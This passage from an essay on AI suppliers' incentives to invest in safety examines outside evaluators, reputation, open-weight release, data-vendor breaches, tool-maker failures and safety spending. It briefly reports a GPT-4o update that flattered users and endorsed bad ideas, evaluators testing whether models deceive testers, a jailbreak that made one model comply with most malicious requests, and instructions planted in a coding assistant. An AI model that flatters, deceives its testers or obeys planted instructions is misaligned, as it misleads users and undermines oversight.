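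Outside evaluators can see some of a supplier's work that customers cannot. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators", published in October 2026, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

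These arrangements address the problem that carmakers had with Takata, which reported tests run by its own subsidiary. An evaluator inside the company could notice that a test had changed after a bad result. But the provider agrees to the evaluator's scope, and these evaluators mostly study whether a model is dangerous in itself, for instance whether it deceives its testers. They are unlikely to test it on a robot maker's warehouse scenes. Their work still gives the robot maker some evidence of the provider's honesty, because a provider that is honest about its hardest tests is probably more honest about the easy ones.

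Concern for reputation can push suppliers to fix faults faster than courts or regulators can. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, without a court order, after people complained that the model flattered them and endorsed obviously bad ideas. Millions of people could easily see the fault, and everyone knew the chatbot was OpenAI's. When a model runs inside an airline's assistant, its faults are harder to see and customers may not know who supplied it.

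A provider's staff also influence how much it spends on safety. Employees of these companies have signed public letters about safety and sometimes resigned over it, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. The employees' strongest concerns are much like the regulators'. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an "irreversible loss of control" of AI in the near future.

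These pressures probably give providers that run their own models strong reasons to prevent catastrophic risks and faults that also appear in their own chatbots. They give much weaker reasons to prevent faults that appear only with a customer's data or instructions, or in a customer's machine. The loss of a vital warning after fine-tuning on sales conversations is one such fault. ChatGPT's users would never encounter it, no regulator would count it as a systemic risk, and a journalist would name the pharmacy rather than the model's provider.

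### Developers of open-weight models

Most of these pressures are weaker for a developer that lets anyone download its model. It may have no popular chatbot of its own. It earns nothing from most copies, so it loses little revenue when customers leave. A provider with an API might notice a thousand assistants forwarding private files, but an open-weight developer learns of such problems only if somebody tells it.

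A bad safety record doesn't seem to stop such a model from spreading. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had by then risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Most of that growth came before the results, so it shows that a model can gain a huge number of users before anyone publishes a test like this one, not that integrators ignored the results.

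A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a careful developer has an extra reason to test before release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models to run more safety tests. Its researchers also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. But OpenAI has a large consumer business and a reputation to protect, and it was already under scrutiny over ChatGPT. A developer without these pressures has less reason to test so thoroughly.

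The law adds some pressure in Europe, where the AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most capable ones. Those have the same systemic-risk duties as equally capable closed models. Meta also offers Llama Guard, a free filter that integrators can run alongside its models. Like OpenAI's filter, it protects only the users of integrators that install it.

These pressures have little effect on harms that arise only in the finished products. Testing before release can catch dangerous knowledge that every copy of a model contains, but it won't catch a misread decimal point at a hospital.

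### Data vendors

A data vendor usually has a few very large customers, so its most serious threat is losing one. In spring 2026 the data company Mercor confirmed a breach that it traced to LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI models. Mercor holds personal details of the expert contractors it hires and material from projects that AI laboratories regard as secret. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and some of the contractors sued the company over their data.

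The risk of losing a customer gives a vendor a strong incentive to spend on safety, even if no law makes it liable. Suppose a vendor expects to earn a profit of $10 million a year from one laboratory for five years. A $2 million programme of checks pays for itself if it reduces the chance of losing that $50 million by four percentage points.

But laboratories punish some failures more than others. A leak of a laboratory's plans harms the laboratory itself. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept confidential material about projects for Meta, Google and xAI in documents that anyone with the link could open, and Scale then restricted access. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale after Meta bought into it that month. Those cutbacks also fit a fear of sharing secrets with a rival better than a judgement about careless labels.

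Careless labels are also easy to miss. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked the test sections of ten widely used public datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with about 6% wrong in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had relied on these labels for years to decide which models were better. In a small study in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model, so a buyer that pays for human judgement may be getting another model's mistakes.

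How vendors treat their workers probably affects quality too, since tired people who earn more by working faster have a reason to skim. The working conditions are better documented than their effect on quality. *Time* reported in 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of abuse and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that made ChatGPT safer for its users, but some of the workers described lasting distress. Contractors in the United States have sued Scale, alleging low pay and psychological harm.

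Customers can also be sued over work that a contractor does for them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI because staff at outside companies review conversations. The users know OpenAI's name, and it has the money to pay them. OpenAI can press its contractors to be more careful with private conversations, but the suit gives it no reason to check whether their labels are accurate.

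Publishers of free datasets have no customers to lose. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a list of billions of links to images, included more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it and worked with child protection organisations to produce a cleaned version, released in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Developers had already trained image models on parts of the original, and the cleanup did not change those models. The children in the pictures suffered the most serious harm, and they had no contract with anyone involved.

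The risk of losing reputation and orders gives commercial vendors good reason to protect secrets and deliver labels that pass the customer's checks. It gives only weak protection to someone injured by a product two steps further down the supply chain. If a cancer detector misses a tumour because of bad labels, the hospital complains to the detector's maker, which then has to trace the fault through the model and the data to one of several vendors. A vendor that labels scans directly for the detector's maker is at least one step closer to the complaint.

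### Tool makers

The software that connects AI models to other systems has failed often enough since 2025 to show how its makers respond. The table lists five of these failures.

| Tool and date | What happened | What the maker did | What it left to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana's connector for AI assistants, June 2025 | A bug could show one organisation's data to another | Took it offline for almost two weeks, repaired it and notified customers | Checking what others might have seen |
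| Anthropic's sample database connector, June 2025 | Trend Micro, a security company, reported a flaw | Made no repair, because it had already retired the code | Repairing their own copies |
| Amazon's coding assistant, July 2025 | An outsider slipped harmful instructions into an official release | Withdrew the release and issued a clean one | Installing the update |
| Salesloft's Drift chatbot, August 2025 | Thieves used its access to copy customers' records from other services | Took Drift offline and hired investigators | Replacing credentials and warning their own customers |
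| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Harmful versions appeared on a public software index | Withdrew them and paused new releases | Finding out whether they had installed one and replacing credentials |

The makers acted quickly when the tool was a current product with their name on it. Asana repaired a fault that nobody is known to have exploited. Amazon said the release had not affected any customer's systems. A company that sells a tool by subscription can lose subscribers, so it has a reason to repair the tool even if its contract excludes nearly all liability.

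Integrators did much of the clean-up work themselves. The theft through Drift affected more than 700 organisations. Salesforce, which held the records that were stolen, said its own platform had no flaw and cut Drift's connection to it. Cloudflare, an internet company, searched its stolen records and replaced 104 of its own access tokens that it found there. It told its customers, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use", publicly taking the blame for a supplier's failure, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot. Cloudflare may have recovered some of its costs from Salesloft, but firms seldom publish settlements of this kind.

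Anthropic's sample connector is a harder case. The company had published it as an example for developers, not a finished product, but people had made more than 5,000 copies of the code before Anthropic retired it. Repairing the original would have taken little work and given everyone who held a copy a corrected version to compare it with. Anthropic could fairly reply that no one should run sample code in a live product without checking it.

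A similar argument arose in April 2026 over the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools. The security company OX Security reported that one part of the standard's official software made it easy for developers to build unsafe products. Anthropic declined to change it, as it considered the behaviour intended and thought developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the software. Individual tool makers then fixed their own products.

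Either position could be right. One safeguard in the standard may cost far less than a separate one in every product, as with the email assistants, but the change might break thousands of working products. Anthropic's choice matters for liability because the company did not have to count the developers' costs as its own when making it.

LiteLLM is the clearest example of the problem with free tools. The harmful versions were available for only a few hours, but programmers downloaded the library millions of times a day, and Mercor traced its breach to those versions. The small start-up that maintained LiteLLM could not have paid for the losses of every company that relied on it, and its licence disclaimed liability for them, so companies such as Mercor bore the losses themselves.

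Large companies have some reason to pay for the safety of tools they all use. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that together gave $12.5 million for open-source software security through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports such projects. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required commercial software makers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and from December 2027 they will have to meet security standards before they sell a product. Volunteers who publish software outside any business are exempt.

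Of the three kinds of supplier, tool makers probably face the most direct pressure over harm in customers' products, because a failed connector does its damage in those products and investigators can often trace it. Data theft attracts attention and falls under a regulator, but neither is true when a refund tool pays the wrong passenger or pays the right one twice. The airline will tell the tool's maker about the error and can refuse to renew the contract, which may well be enough pressure if the airline can easily replace the tool.

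### Published activity and actual spending

Most of what outsiders know about suppliers' safety effort comes from the system cards, research papers and plans for dangerous capabilities that suppliers publish. These documents describe safety activities, but they don't show how much the work cost or how much worthwhile work was left undone. Their length is also an unreliable measure of effort, because a supplier could write more about a model even if it had done less testing.

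Spending on safety is hard to check, as one rare promise about resources shows. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI systems. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything near that share, and that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for computing power. By then the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Bernard and Hendrix list an unfulfilled pledge about computing power among the grievances in the October 2026 suits. A promise about spending may therefore have legal consequences, which could lead OpenAI's competitors to avoid making one.

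Even honestly reported figures on safety spending would be hard to interpret. If a provider raises its safety budget from $100 million to $150 million while its research budget grows from $1 billion to $3 billion, safety spending falls from 10% to 5% of the research budget. Providers would also disagree about what counts as safety. Training a model to invent fewer facts prevents harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell, and a provider would do much of that work even without liability. Data vendors would have the same difficulty classifying checks on their labels, as would tool makers classifying ordinary repairs.

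Neither kind of record shows how a supplier would respond to a different liability rule. A provider that spends heavily today may be responding to the families' suits, the Commission or its own researchers, and might spend no more if it also had to pay for harm in its customers' products, while one that spends little might respond strongly to such a rule or stop serving hospitals. To find out, researchers would need to observe a supplier before and after its liability changed and compare it with one whose liability stayed the same.
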